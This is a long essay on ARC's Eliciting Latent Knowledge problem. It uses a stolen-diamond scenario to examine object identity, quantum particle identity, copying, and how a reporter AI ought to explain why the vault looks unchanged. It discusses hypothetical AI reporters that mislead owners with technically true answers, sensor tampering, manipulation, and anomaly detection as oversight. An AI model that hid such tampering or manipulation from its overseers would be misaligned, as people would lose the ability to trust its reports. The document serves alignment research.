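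Even a tiny proportion of foreign atoms in a diamond is a large number of atoms. A one-carat stone contains about 10²² atoms, so one part per million is 10¹⁶. If these are all nitrogen, they weigh about a quarter of a microgram and lie roughly 18 nanometres apart. Many natural diamonds contain much more nitrogen than that, and jewellers still sell them as diamonds. So if the vault's AI replaced 10¹⁶ carbon atoms with nitrogen, the honest answer to the owner's question would still be yes.

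A large enough change would make the answer no. If the AI replaced every second carbon atom with silicon, the result would be silicon carbide, which jewellers sell as moissanite, a diamond substitute. At some smaller number of replacements, a chemist who knew the position of every atom might hesitate over what to call the stone. This is the sorites paradox again, with replacements instead of removals.

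People have also begun to write marks inside diamonds. Troy Ardon, a researcher at GIA, and his colleagues fired focused laser pulses into natural diamonds to knock carbon atoms out of place, leaving vacancies. They then heated the stones slowly so that the vacancies moved to existing pairs of nitrogen atoms. A vacancy between two nitrogen atoms forms a defect called H3, which instruments can detect. The marks showed up clearly in a diamond with few H3 defects of its own, and the laser did no visible damage. The researchers could not make their marks stand out in a diamond that already had many H3 defects, even with high-energy pulses.

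They hope to give each gem an internal code, like a QR code, to prevent fraud and make stones easier to trace. This assumes that a diamond is still the same diamond after the laser marks it, since otherwise the code could not be used to trace it.

Foreign atoms can even add to a gem's value. GIA's Chloe Peaker studies rare grey, blue and violet diamonds, whose colour nobody has seen in laboratory-grown or treated stones. She suspects the colour comes from defects that contain a metal, nitrogen and hydrogen, though she warns against identifying the cause from one piece of evidence. If she is right, a thief who replaced every foreign atom in such a diamond with carbon would make it purer but less valuable.

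The amount of foreign matter in a diamond is a poor guide to what its owner would want to know. Suppose the thief buries a million tiny machines in the stone, each a cube 100 nanometres across. At 176 atoms per cubic nanometre, each machine displaces about 176 million carbon atoms, and together they displace less than 2 × 10¹⁴. That is under a fiftieth of the number of nitrogen atoms in a stone with one part per million of nitrogen. If the machines do nothing, it is hard to deny that the diamond is still there, yet most owners would much rather hear about the machines than about the nitrogen.

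### Bob's "7" and Bob's "Paris"

ARC discusses a similar case under the heading "magical nanotechnology", but puts the machines in a person's brain. In its example, Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he says "7". Tiny machines in his brain have altered the electric field in a neuron, which ultimately made him say it. If someone asks the reporter why Bob said "7", ARC is content with the answer "randomness".

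ARC reasons that a human observer has no further explanation that the machines would contradict. She already treats the detailed chemistry of Bob's neurons as noise, and ARC lets the reporter treat the chemistry of the machines the same way. ARC uses "chance" to mean whatever the human doesn't model. If she models the world in more detail, it might be better for the reporter to say that something beyond her understanding has happened, but ARC does not think the difference matters much.

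Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob says "Paris". This time the observer can explain his answer by saying that he knows it and is inclined to be honest. She may have no idea how memory works, but her explanation still refers to a real process in Bob's brain, the one he normally uses to recall facts. If someone had replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer and makes his neurons produce the word, it would be "unambiguously wrong" to say that Bob answered as he did because he learned it in school.

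So the reporter may leave out a strange cause when the human had no explanation, but it must not repeat a human explanation that has become false. This fits another passage, where ARC wants a reporter to notice if tiny computers have taken control of people's neurons, because the computers are then the reason the people still seem normal.

The same distinction applies to the diamond. Its owner has no theory about why a particular nitrogen atom is where it is. If a machine put it there, "chance" would be an acceptable explanation by ARC's standard. But she does have a theory about why the stone sparkles, which is that diamond bends light strongly. Suppose the thief hollows out the stone and fills the shell with machinery that steers light just as solid diamond would. The camera would show no difference, but the reporter could no longer say that the stone sparkles because it is diamond all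 the way through.

ARC's treatment of the "7" is less convincing if the number matters to somebody. Suppose Alice uses Bob's number to choose which of ten guards will watch the vault, and the thief has bribed guard 7. Most people take "random" to mean that nobody arranged the number. The reporter's answer is false in that sense, and the thief's plan depends on Alice believing it.

How the owner phrases her question also matters. ARC does not expect a reporter to volunteer that someone's neurons are full of machines that are currently doing little. But if the owner asks, "Has anyone put machines inside my diamond?", she is using words she understands, and anyone who had watched the thief would know the answer. That seems to satisfy ARC's definition of narrow elicitation, so the reporter should say yes. The reporter is excused only when the change involves concepts she lacks.

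### The mirrored dog

Some changes are harmless to one kind of thing and fatal to another. A commenter on *Implications of automated ontology identification* suggested that the cases people can label might be enough to teach a system when to stop extending a concept to new situations. Alex Flint, who works on AI alignment, replied with a story about a robot surgeon that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the last molecule.

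The dog's new, mirrored body is in perfect order, but the dog will starve because it cannot live on any food on Earth. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, a property called chirality, and an animal can digest only the forms it evolved with. Flint adds that if the people who trained the system had never heard of chirality, even an autopsy would baffle them, because every organ would look healthy.

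Flint thinks the diamond would obviously still be in the vault if a robot mirrored it instead, and that nobody would mind. Yet mirroring is geometrically as simple as moving or turning, which harm neither dogs nor diamonds. He concludes that a system could tell which operations are safe for which things only if it knew what people value about those things. He then makes a wider argument about where a reporter could get such knowledge.

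In a later reply he considers letting the system refuse to answer whenever a case is unlike its training data. But a diamond in a new position is also technically unlike the training data, and the reporter should answer confidently about that. He thinks we want the system to detect cases that are unfamiliar "with respect to our values". The designers could forbid mirroring outright, but another operation would soon raise the same problem. If they forbade every very sophisticated plan, their system would lose out to those of less careful competitors.

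The dog is a better example of his point than the diamond is. If we reflect a perfect diamond lattice in a suitable plane, there is a carbon atom everywhere there was one before. In a real stone, the flaws, foreign atoms and any unevenness in the cut would swap sides, but the rest of the crystal would have the same structure. A system could work this out from geometry, without knowing anything about why people like diamonds.

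Quartz would have been a better example than diamond. Its crystals come in left-handed and right-handed forms, which turn polarised light in opposite directions, so mirroring one makes a physical difference. Most people who kept a quartz crystal in a vault wouldn't care, but someone who needed it for an optical instrument might care a great deal. In this case, Flint is right that one has to know what the owner wants the crystal for to tell whether the change matters.

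The commenter replied that we may not need to know so much. For any set of training cases, there might be a larger set that we can be sure is "definitely not going too far", given some fairly weak assumptions. The simplest members of this larger set are cases that follow logically from the training cases. A reporter could answer only within the larger set, and the commenter expects any solution to ELK to look something like this. He also thinks there are many hidden cases, and that ELK is mainly for these.

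This is a good reply for ELK's purpose, since thefts and fakes don't require extending the concept of a diamond to mirror images. But logic alone doesn't extend the training cases very far. A diamond in the left half of the vault must be in the vault, but no number of examples implies that a diamond is still a diamond after someone turns it to an angle that none of them showed. To include that case and exclude the mirrored dog, the "fairly weak assumptions" must already distinguish turning from mirroring, and the commenter doesn't say what those assumptions are.

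Even a vet who understands chirality may have no settled answer to whether a dog is "healthy" when its body works perfectly but no food can sustain it. The dog's owner could avoid much of this trouble by asking whether the dog will be alive in two months, which has a definite answer that a good predictor could predict. Flint accepts that ordinary questions about food would expose the plan, but he worries that nobody would think to ask them.

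### Changes that matter later

The same worry applies when the owner has no concept of what someone has done to her diamond. Suppose she locked it up in 1890, six years before anyone discovered radioactivity, and the thief replaced some of its carbon with carbon-14. Carbon-14 is radioactive but has practically the same chemistry as ordinary carbon, and each atom eventually decays into nitrogen. Replacing one atom in a million would cause about 38,000 decays a second, which would do her little harm. Replacing a much larger share could burn her skin if she wore the stone.

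A reporter that told her the diamond was still in the vault would be right, but it could not explain the change in terms she knew. She could still have asked whether the stone was safe to wear, a question that made sense in 1890 and had a clear answer for anyone who understood what had happened. In such a case, narrow elicitation can reveal the danger without a new concept, provided the owner asks about consequences as well as the diamond.

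Asking about consequences doesn't help if the change manipulates the owner's judgment. Machines in the stone could make it sparkle in a pattern chosen so that, after five years of looking at it, she gladly gives it to the thief. The diamond is in the vault until the day she hands it over. She is healthy and content, and she would say the gift was her own idea. The reporter could answer all her usual questions truthfully without giving her any reason to reject the plan.

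Christiano and colleagues call this subtle manipulation. In their version, a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible designs a ten-second advertisement, and five years later the person who watched it decides to devote her time to making them. Such manipulation is a serious problem for ARC because its plan for powerful AI leaves people's wiser future selves to answer the hard questions about what they want. ARC says narrow elicitation cannot deal with it. A narrow reporter can reveal that the people on camera are really dead, but cannot distinguish random noise from a clever plan that works for reasons people don't understand.

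ARC therefore relies on the fact that such manipulation is rare unless someone selects their actions very carefully, rather than asking the reporter to detect it. Before the thief begins, the owner has no preference among the many patterns in which her diamond might sparkle. After almost any of them, she would still want to keep it, and only the thief's pattern leads her to approve of the gift. If she goes by what she would think on average across all the patterns, rather than what she will think after the thief's, the gift looks like a mistake.

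Suppose *n* patterns seem equally good to her now. Let *fᵢ* be 1 if she would approve of the gift after seeing pattern *i*, and 0 otherwise. The thief relies on the value for the pattern he chose, which is 1. ARC's idea is to use the average, (*f*₁ + … + *fₙ*) ÷ *n*. If only one pattern in a million has this effect, the average is 0.000001. Nobody has to understand how the pattern works, or even know that there was any manipulation.

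ARC admits that making the idea precise brings "a ton of complications". One is that the AI has to say what would have happened if things had gone differently. This is fairly easy for its own actions, since it already compares the results of many possible plans. It is much harder for someone else's choices, such as the thief's, and ARC thinks this problem could well remain unsolved even after someone solves narrow ELK. The owner's AI must also be able to reason about manipulation roughly as well as the thief can. If it never considers that there might be a thief, it cannot protect the owner. If it suspects one but cannot work out which patterns he considered, ARC hopes that more abstract reasoning will be enough, which it calls plausible but far from certain.

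Averaging can also give the wrong answer when nobody is manipulating anyone. ARC imagines that people can think clearly only in air of a certain composition and pressure, and that in other kinds of air they very slowly go mad. An AI that considered many possible atmospheres would find that people go mad in most of them, and it might conclude that the mad people's opinions were right and the sane people's were the exception. Averaging alone cannot distinguish the sane person from the owner who gives away her diamond, because both are rare cases.

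ARC proposes letting the AI overrule the average when one situation is closest to the conditions in which people have always lived. The AI cannot just trust whatever would have happened without its help, because that might include the thief's plan. It therefore needs either some idea of which new conditions could impair human judgment or enough caution to keep changes slow. ARC expects fairly simple reasoning to be enough, since ordinary changes in the environment, unlike a thief, don't adapt to defeat it.

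## Copying the diamond and exchanging its particles

A thief could also build a perfect copy of the diamond, with the right kind of atom in every place, put it on the pedestal and walk out with the original. The vault would then contain a diamond that no jeweller could tell from the original, but it wouldn't be the one the owner locked up. Anyone who had watched the thief would know that the owner's diamond is now in his house, so this is a hidden case however good the copy is.

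Cruder versions of this fraud do happen. GIA (2021) reported that its Antwerp laboratory had received a diamond bearing the report number of another stone, which GIA had graded in 2010. The submitted diamond weighed 1.497 carats, one milligram less than the original's 1.502, and was 0.06 millimetres shallower. The graders concluded from such differences that it was not the same stone. They would have found no such differences in a perfect copy, even though it too would have been a different stone.

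Now suppose the thief shakes both stones in a bag, takes one without looking and puts the other on the pedestal. Nobody films the bag, and neither stone has a mark. Someone who had followed the stones through the shaking would know which was which, so the answer is hidden here too, perhaps forever. A reporter that gave "yes" a probability of one half would be right, and the owner could read that as an even chance that the thief has her diamond. That is very different from the 0.64 a reporter might learn from people's disagreement about a rebuilt boat. If the thief left both stones in the vault, the reporter could answer "yes" with certainty, although nobody could tell which one was hers.

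Some people will feel that if no trace of the stones' paths survives anywhere, there is no longer a fact about which stone is hers. A related thought is that if nothing distinguishes two things, they must be one thing.

### Black's two spheres

The converse of Leibniz's Law is the identity of indiscernibles, the principle that if *a* and *b* share all their properties, they are one thing. It is much more controversial than the law. Black (1952) attacked it in *The Identity of Indiscernibles*, a dialogue between a defender, A, and a critic, B.

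A first offers a quick proof that two things always differ in some property. If *a* and *b* are two things, *a* has the property of being identical with *a*, and *b* lacks it. B replies that this only repeats that *a* and *b* are two. The principle is interesting only if it excludes such properties.

A then argues that we can discover that there are two things only by finding a difference between them. If no test could reveal a difference, it would be meaningless to suppose that there were two. Otherwise, A says, you might have nine extra hands, all indistinguishable from your left one, and never know it.

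B answers by imagining a universe that contains only two spheres of pure iron, each a mile across, with the same temperature and colour. Whatever is true of one sphere is true of the other. For example, each is the same distance from a sphere of iron. A tries to call one of them "*a*", but B objects that there is nobody in that universe to pick one out. A visitor could put a red mark on one, but that would change the universe B described. Saying that the spheres are in different places doesn't help either, because the only reason to call the places different is that different spheres occupy them.

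B also denies that counting things requires telling them apart. Two similar magnetic poles very close together produce a characteristic field, and we can work out from it that there are two without examining either separately. He suggests that physicists count the electrons in an atom in a similar way.

A is still unconvinced at the end of Black's dialogue, and a defender of the principle could also reply that B has described one sphere in two places at once. This reply is consistent, but it is easier to believe that there could be two spheres exactly alike.

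Unlike the spheres, the stones from the bag differ in their relations to everything else, since one is on the pedestal and the other is in the thief's pocket. Even A would agree that there are two. The owner wants to know which one is hers, and B's point about counting doesn't help her. She can appeal instead to the ordinary belief that each stone followed an unbroken path inside the bag, whether or not anyone recorded it. Quantum mechanics makes that belief doubtful for particles.

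### Particles without labels

Physicists call two particles identical, or indistinguishable, when they have the same mass, charge and other permanent properties, even if they are in different places. The term also applies to atoms of the same isotope, whose nuclei have the same number of protons and the same number of neutrons. The physicist Matt Strassler insists that such atoms are identical whatever their surroundings, and that much of physics would be different if they weren't.

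The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Identity and Individuality in Quantum Theory* (2000) uses two particles and two boxes to illustrate what is new here. If exchanging the particles makes a difference, there are four equally likely arrangements: both in the left box, both in the right, and two ways of having one in each. So the chance of finding one in each box is 1/2. For the particles called bosons, exchange does not produce a new arrangement, so there are only three and the chance is 1/3. Fermions, such as electrons, cannot share a state, so if each box is a single state, the only arrangement is one particle in each.

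A carbon-12 atom, the common kind of carbon, is a boson. Suppose that one such atom is in state *α* and another in state *β*, where a state covers everything about an atom's position and motion. Quantum mechanics describes the pair by

*ψ*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = [*α*(*x*₁)*β*(*x*₂) + *β*(*x*₁)*α*(*x*₂)] / √2.

Exchanging the labels 1 and 2 swaps the two terms, so their sum stays the same. For fermions, the second term is subtracted from the first, so the exchange multiplies *ψ* by −1. No measurement could reveal this change of sign either, because predictions depend on the squared size of *ψ*.

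Experiments make it harder to believe that atoms have hidden labels. Suppose two carbon-12 nuclei approach each other from the left and the right, collide, and fly off at right angles, one up and one down. The nucleus from the left could have gone up or down, and each possibility has an amplitude *f*, a number whose squared size gives a probability. If the nuclei were labelled, these would be distinct events, so we would square each amplitude and then add, which gives 2|*f*|². For identical nuclei we add first and then square, which gives |*f* + *f*|² = 4|*f*|². Identical nuclei should therefore come out at right angles twice as often as labelled nuclei would, and physicists have observed this. Hermann Weyl, whom the encyclopedia quotes, compared such particles to twins called Mike and Ike, neither of whom could say which he was, even in principle.

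Yudkowsky (2008), in *Identity Isn't In Specific Atoms*, used this physics in an argument about people. He asks the reader to imagine snapping one's fingers and making two helium-4 atoms in a balloon change places without crossing the space between them. He calls the supposed swap "physical nonsense" because the result is the same configuration as before, not just a similar one. He concludes that an exact replica of a person cannot be someone else just because it consists of different atoms. In his view, cause and effect connect a person to her past, whether or not her particles are the same.

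Yudkowsky also has an argument that does not depend on quantum mechanics. Even if every particle carried an invisible tag, such as "electron #234,567", the tags would not affect how anything moved, so they could not be what leads people to say that they are the same person as yesterday. This is persuasive for tags that have no effects, but less so for an atom's path through space, which can leave traces and can matter to people.

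The debate about ELK does not seem to have considered exchanging the diamond's particles in this way, so applying the argument to the vault extends it from the philosophy of physics. If two carbon-12 atoms in the diamond exchanged their exact states, quantum mechanics would give no reason to think that anything had happened. The same is true of an atom in the diamond and one in the thief's pocket. A reporter could truthfully say that the vault was unchanged, and it would not be hiding an undetectable robbery. A commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that the atoms would have to exchange their momentum and any internal excitation as well as their positions.

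### Following an atom by its position

To exchange atoms, a real thief has to pull one out, carry it away and put another in its place. Physicists can easily describe this as two atoms on two different paths, because in practice they don't apply the exchange rules to everything in the universe at once.

Goyal (2026), in *Identical Quantum Particles as Potential Parts*, describes how physicists first model each particle as an individual, then check whether the particles' wave functions, which give the chance of finding each particle in any place, overlap. If there is practically no overlap, as with two electrons in separate hydrogen atoms, this model is good enough and each particle can have its own description. Physicists apply the exchange rules only when the wave functions do overlap, as with the two electrons in a helium atom.

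Without this "no-overlap rule", physicists could not describe a measurement on one of two positrons in separate traps, because the exchange rules normally forbid measuring "positron 1" alone. If they calculated its average position anyway, they would get a point midway between the traps, where there is no positron.

The rule seems to cover the carbon nuclei in a diamond, although Goyal does not discuss crystals. Neighbouring nuclei are about 0.154 nanometres apart, and each moves only a few thousandths of a nanometre from its site. "The nucleus at this site" therefore refers to the same nucleus from one day to the next, and a good enough observer could follow it from there into the thief's jar.

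Neighbouring atoms, however, share the electrons that bond them together, and these electrons' wave functions overlap throughout the crystal. Even in a diamond that nobody has touched, there is therefore no good answer to which of today's bonding electrons was at a given atom yesterday. Goyal proposes that these electrons are only potential parts, which become actual parts when something separates them, as when an atom loses all its electrons. If being the same diamond required having the same electrons, no diamond could be said to last from one moment to the next. The view that a diamond goes where its matter goes is therefore tenable only if "matter" means the nuclei, which make up more than 99.9 per cent of the diamond's mass.

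There is still some disagreement about how to describe particles that can be tracked. The philosopher of physics Simon Saunders argues in *The Gibbs Paradox* (2018) that quantum particles can sometimes be told apart by their trajectories yet remain indistinguishable, because a trajectory is not one of a particle's permanent properties. In *The Concept 'Indistinguishable'* (2020), he allows that exchanged particles may have completely different positions and momenta. *The Gibbs Paradox and the Distinguishability of Identical Particles* (2010) argues the opposite, that particles whose wave functions stay narrow and separate are as distinguishable as classical ones, and that exchanging them produces a different state.

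The owner doesn't have to choose between the two views, because on either one someone could have followed the atoms. The slow thief's replacements were therefore real events that involved tools, broken bonds and carbon moving in and out of the building. The bag case is even easier because two one-carat diamonds never overlap, so quantum mechanics gives no reason to doubt that one particular stone ended up on the pedestal.

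*Some Hacky ELK Ideas* points out that events like these can also leave early signs that a predictor would use, even if the sensor readings look normal afterwards. An exchange of two atoms alone involves no thief or tools and has no such signs.

### Whether particles are individuals

Several of the physicists who created quantum mechanics concluded that particles are not individuals. French and Krause, in *Identity in physics*, call this the Received View and have tried to give it a formal basis. According to the encyclopedia, their framework has two sorts of basic object because ordinary mathematics assumes that everything is identical with itself. For everyday things, "*x* = *y*" makes sense. For quantum particles it is not a proper formula, so the question whether this electron is that one has no answer, not even an unknown one. A collection of particles still has a definite number of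 members, but they cannot be ordered as first, second and third.

Saunders has tried to show that particles can be distinct objects without hidden labels. His example is two electrons in a joint state in which their spins are always opposite. Neither electron has a property that the other lacks, but each has a spin opposite to the other's and not to its own, so they cannot be one thing. The same reasoning works for Black's spheres, since each is some distance from the other and zero distance from itself.

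French and Krause, among others, think Saunders's argument is circular, because there must already be two electrons before one can be related to the other. This objection is serious if the relation is supposed to explain why there are two, but less so if the aim is only to show that treating them as two is consistent with the physics. Even if Saunders is right, we can't use his relation to tell which electron was which, because it holds equally in both directions.

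French himself accepts that quantum statistics are compatible with particles being individuals, with some caveats. In the example with the boxes, the odd counting might show only that fewer states are available to the particles, not that they lack identities. Dieks (2023), in *Quantum Individuality*, describes a newer rival to the Received View. On this view, the world does not fundamentally consist of particles, but the particles that emerge are distinguishable and have identities in the ordinary way. Goyal thinks decades of argument have produced no consensus.

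These accounts mostly make the same predictions. A predictor trained to forecast sensor readings would gain nothing by favouring one of them, so it might contain no answer to whether a bonding electron is the same one that was there yesterday. That doesn't prevent an answer to the owner's question, because she asked about a diamond, and even French and Krause's framework treats everyday objects as individuals.

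### How exact a copy can be

Quantum mechanics also limits what "exact copy" can mean. Suppose a machine could copy any quantum state onto a blank particle. Given a particle in state *α* it would produce *αα*, and given one in a quite different state *β* it would produce *ββ*. A particle can also be in a combination of the two, (*α* + *β*)/√2. Quantum processes act on each part of a combination separately, so the machine would have to produce

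(*αα* + *ββ*) / √2.

But two particles that were each in the combined state would be described by

(*α* + *β*)(*α* + *β*) / 2 = (*αα* + *αβ* + *βα* + *ββ*) / 2.

These are not the same, so no machine can copy every state. This result, the no-cloning theorem, causes trouble for engineers. Metal Tech News (2023) reports that the usual ways of detecting and amplifying computer bits destroy quantum ones, and that devices for relaying quantum signals cannot rely on "copy and paste".

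The theorem applies only to unknown states, since someone who knows how to prepare a state can prepare it twice. The thief cannot find out exactly how every atom in the owner's diamond is vibrating, so he cannot copy its exact state. But this hardly protects her. A copy with the right atoms in the right places would look the same, and the vibrations change so quickly that her own diamond will not be in its present state a moment from now. If the diamond were hers only in that exact state, it would stop being hers almost immediately, even if no one touched it.

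Quantum teleportation transfers an unknown state, but the original loses it. The method uses entanglement, a link between particles that means neither can be fully described on its own. Scientific American describes an experiment that entangled two whole diamonds, each three millimetres across, by splitting a laser beam between them so that they briefly shared a single vibration. The vibration belonged to neither diamond in particular, but the diamonds remained separate objects.

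In 2019 a team at Yokohama National University teleported the state of a photon, a particle of light, into a carbon atom inside a diamond. According to *Researchers teleport information within a diamond* (2019), the team first entangled the carbon with an electron at a nearby defect. The electron then absorbed the photon, and the photon's state passed to the carbon. Hideo Kosaka, one of the researchers, told Lab Manager that the method does not destroy the stored information. This is consistent with the original losing its state, because the information survives in the carbon after the photon is gone. Futurism explains that teleportation recreates information in another place, rather than moving the thing itself as in science fiction.

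Nobody can teleport a whole diamond, but a thief who could would need about 10²² carbon atoms at home to receive its quantum state. He would have stolen the diamond if its identity follows its state, but if its identity follows its matter, he would have wrecked it and left the remains in the vault. Two stones would never have an equal claim to that state, whereas two ships had a claim to be Theseus's. A thief who only wants the right atoms in the right places can make as many copies as he likes.

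"The right atoms" could mean atoms of the right element or of the right isotope. About 1.1 per cent of natural carbon is carbon-13, which has one more neutron than carbon-12 but almost the same chemistry. The owner's diamond contains roughly 10²⁰ of these heavier atoms, scattered through the crystal. If the thief builds his copy from unsorted natural carbon, the two stones will have different isotopes at about 2 × 0.011 × 0.989, or 2.2 per cent, of their sites. Unlike exchanging two carbon-12 atoms, exchanging a carbon-12 atom for a carbon-13 atom makes a physical difference that instruments can detect.

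The difference doesn't affect whether the copy is a diamond. *Diamond maximizer*, a thought experiment about an AI that makes as much diamond as possible, defines a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons. By that definition, the thief's copy contains as much diamond as the original.

An owner with a complete record of where the carbon-13 atoms were in her diamond could identify it even after a thief had mixed it up with a copy. The record would take up about 9 × 10²⁰ bits, or around a hundred million terabytes. But the isotope at each site is classical information, which the no-cloning theorem does not protect, so a thief with enough time could copy the pattern too. The record would then match both stones, and the owner would have to find out where each had been to know which was hers.

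## Asking why the diamond looks unchanged

The owner's diamond differs from a perfect copy only in its history, and ARC relies on history in the borderline cases too. The reporter must correctly explain why the stone on the pedestal looks the same, even if it leaves open whether the stone is "the same" one.

Christiano and colleagues illustrate this with people, whose safety they care about more than a diamond's. Someone who sees healthy people on camera assumes that the people are well and that the camera is working. But the data may not come from the camera, the camera may be pointing at a moving picture, or the people may be actors trained to look happy. In each case, someone had to do extra work. A moving picture could show almost anything, and it shows people going about their business only because someone made sure it did.

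The reporter doesn't have to describe that work. Suppose a kidnapper replaces a man with a double, using technology nobody has heard of. ARC would accept a reporter that attributed the resemblance to chance, but not one that said he was the same man as yesterday and people don't change much in a day.

### The chair and the strawberry

ARC illustrates gradual replacement with a chair. An AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while people think of chairs as solid things that stay put. At 7:06 someone asks the AI whether this is the chair she was sitting on a minute ago. The AI should say yes, even though its physics may contain no lasting objects, because for her "being the same chair" explains why the chair at 7:06 looks like the one at 7:05.

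Now suppose that someone secretly replaced the chair at 7:05 with a matching one. It would be unambiguously wrong to say that the chair looks the same because "nothing has happened to it". If the intruder instead replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people might disagree about whether it was still the same chair. But it would be just as wrong to say that nothing had happened to it, since it looks the same only because the intruder picked matching pieces.

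That statement is false whichever theory of identity is right. Suzy and Andy disagreed about which boat was Drifter but agreed about what John had done with every plank.

Asking what happened also avoids the problem that gradual replacement creates for identity. The slow thief changes so little each day that, from one morning to the next, it is nearly true that the stone looks the same because nothing has happened to it. Over ten years, this explanation is completely false. Both judgments can be right because small changes add up, whereas if each day's stone is the same stone as the previous day's, the last must be the same stone as the first. The reporter must therefore compare the stone with the one the owner locked up, because comparing it with yesterday's stone would hide almost everything the thief had done.

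In another of ARC's examples, someone asks an AI to create a strawberry on a plate from scratch, and it puts one together out of atoms. ARC doesn't expect the reporter to settle whether this is really a strawberry, because it isn't clear which patterns of atoms count. But the reporter should be able to explain why the thing is like a strawberry. If the AI's methods were completely alien to people, the best it could say might be that something had happened that people can't understand. Anyone who wanted a strawberry grown on a plant would then know that this wasn't one.

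The AI might also have made a plant with the right DNA and picked the strawberry from that. It would then be unclear whether this was a strawberry plant, so she could ask where it came from. An ordinary plant grew from a seed, which came from an earlier plant, and so on back to one that existed before the AI did anything strange. That early plant was certainly a strawberry plant, and the AI's plant has no such ancestor. The equivalent starting point for the vault is the day the owner locked up a stone that everyone agrees was her diamond.

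### Testing for the usual reason

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes how trainers might answer this question by examining the predictor instead of trusting a reporter. They collect many cases in which the diamond appears to stay in the vault and does. Then they look inside the predictor for an explanation of why it forecasts an undisturbed diamond in those cases. When a new plan produces the same forecast, they check whether the explanation still applies, and treat the plan as suspicious if it doesn't.

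The explanation has to be about the predictor's calculations, because the fact that people trained it to match reality would explain a forecast of a faked video equally well. A simple predictor might treat diamonds as basic objects that stay the same by assumption. In a predictor that simulates physics, the image might be steady because light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms.

Ordinary anomaly detection looks for unusual inputs, but a mechanistic anomaly can occur on an input that looks normal if the network processes it in an unusual way.

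The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a small example. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that live or die according to simple rules, and a glider is a pattern of five live cells that travels diagonally across it. Some scientists who know none of this have two sensors, A and B, each firing on 0.1 per cent of time steps. If the sensors were independent, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001 per cent of steps (0.001 × 0.001), but it does so on 0.01 per cent, a hundred times as often.

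The scientists train a predictor and find in it the explanation that a glider appears and nothing gets in its way between A and B. To learn whether a glider caused a particular pair of signals, they check whether a glider appeared and had a clear path. If one glider hits A and a different glider hits B at the right moment, the sensors give the same readings, but the explanation doesn't hold because no single glider travelled from A to B. ARC also considers a glider that hits some debris, starts to fall apart, and recovers when it hits more debris. This case is similar to the rebuilt diamond, and ARC thinks the test would probably not count it as a glider.

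Real predictors are much harder to explain than this. When ARC proposed the method, it did not yet have an adequate definition of "explanation", and about a third of its research went into finding one.

### The perfect replica

If a robber swaps the diamond for a glass fake between two frames of the video, the usual explanation fails, because the arrangement of atoms has changed. A perfect copy is a harder case, since its atoms have the same arrangement.

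ARC's answer depends on why a diamond's atoms normally stay where they are. Each one sits in a potential well, a low-energy position that it returns to when nudged, like a marble at the bottom of a bowl. Detaching a carbon atom takes more than four hundred times the energy of a typical jolt from heat at room temperature, so heat practically never dislodges one.

Removing the whole stone is far more than a nudge, so the potential wells can't explain why the pedestal holds the same arrangement of atoms afterwards. The arrangement is the same because the robber built a copy. The usual explanation therefore fails, even though no examination of the new stone would reveal anything wrong. ARC adds that if the diamond still appears on camera for the normal reason after a robber acts, we could plausibly define the robber's action as "not stealing the diamond".

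The test would have to cover the whole period since the day the owner locked up her stone. Once the copy is on the pedestal, its own potential wells hold its atoms in place, so a test that began the morning after the swap would find nothing unusual.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reaches the same verdict on an atomic replica of a strawberry. A strawberry's colour, seeds and flavour normally go together because it grew that way, but in the replica they go together because a machine copied them all, and it could have copied some without the others. ARC at first considered this verdict a bug, but now thinks it is exactly right. Someone who asks an AI to take her across town doesn't want it to kill her and create a perfect copy at the other end, even if the AI thinks that atoms have no fixed identity. A warning would do her no harm, though she might find it unnecessary if she believed that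 the copy would be her.

### The earlier cases

ARC discusses the perfect copy of the diamond, and its chair example covers gradual replacement. The other rows of this table apply the same test to cases from earlier sections.

| What happened | Is her diamond still there? | Does the usual explanation of its look hold? | What the reporter should add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touched the stone | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
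| A thief replaced its atoms one by one | Unsettled | No | Someone has replaced all the carbon |
| A thief took it apart and rebuilt it | Unsettled | No | Someone dismantled it and put it back together |
| A thief buried idle machines in it | Yes | Yes | There are machines inside, if she asks |
| A thief hollowed it out and filled it with machinery that steers light | Unsettled | No | Machinery makes it sparkle |
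| A thief left a perfect copy | No | No | The thief has the original |
| A thief shook it in a bag with a copy and put one back | Nobody knows | No | There is an even chance that he has hers |
| Two of its carbon-12 atoms exchanged their exact states | Yes | Yes | Nothing, because nothing happened |

The test helps most when there is no settled answer to whether the diamond is still in the vault. The owner learns that somebody has been in her vault, and she gets the facts she needs to decide for herself whether the stone is the same.

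Asking why the diamond looks unchanged doesn't help with the idle machines, because the diamond looks as it does for the usual reason. ARC accepts this limitation, as it did with the nanotechnology behind Bob's "7".

### What counts as usual

"The usual reason" is itself a vague phrase. A speck of dust on the diamond hardly counts as something happening to it, and there is no exact number of replaced atoms at which a change begins to count. ARC suggests that an explanation should account for 99.9 per cent of the pattern in the training data for gliders and 99.9999 per cent for strawberries, but these figures are only illustrations and don't settle the matter. Vagueness is less of a problem here than in questions of identity, because when it is unclear whether enough has happened to matter, the reporter can still report how much has happened. An owner can understand "someone has replaced 12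 per cent of the carbon" without a theory of persistence.

People may also be wrong about the usual reason. Christiano and colleagues imagine people who blame flu on miasma, or bad air, while their AI knows about viruses. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the AI should say that miasma was present, because the pattern people explain by miasma has a real cause. It should not say this if a terrorist poisoned the guests. So the usual reason is whatever actually causes the pattern, even if people describe it badly. ARC admits that the boundaries are fuzzier here, and wouldn't treat a wrong answer about miasma as a convincing failure.

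The usual explanation can also fail because of harmless events. If a jeweller takes the diamond out, cleans it and returns it, it is on the pedestal tonight because she put it back. Whether the test flags this depends on the training cases. The trainers can't be sure that those cases are free of tampering, but they may be confident that tampering accounts for at most a small share *ε* of them. Suppose different reasons account for shares *p*₁, …, *p*ₙ of the training cases. The Alignment Research Center calls a set of reasons plausibly good if its shares add up to at least 1 − *ε*. The test flags a new case as suspicious if at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it.

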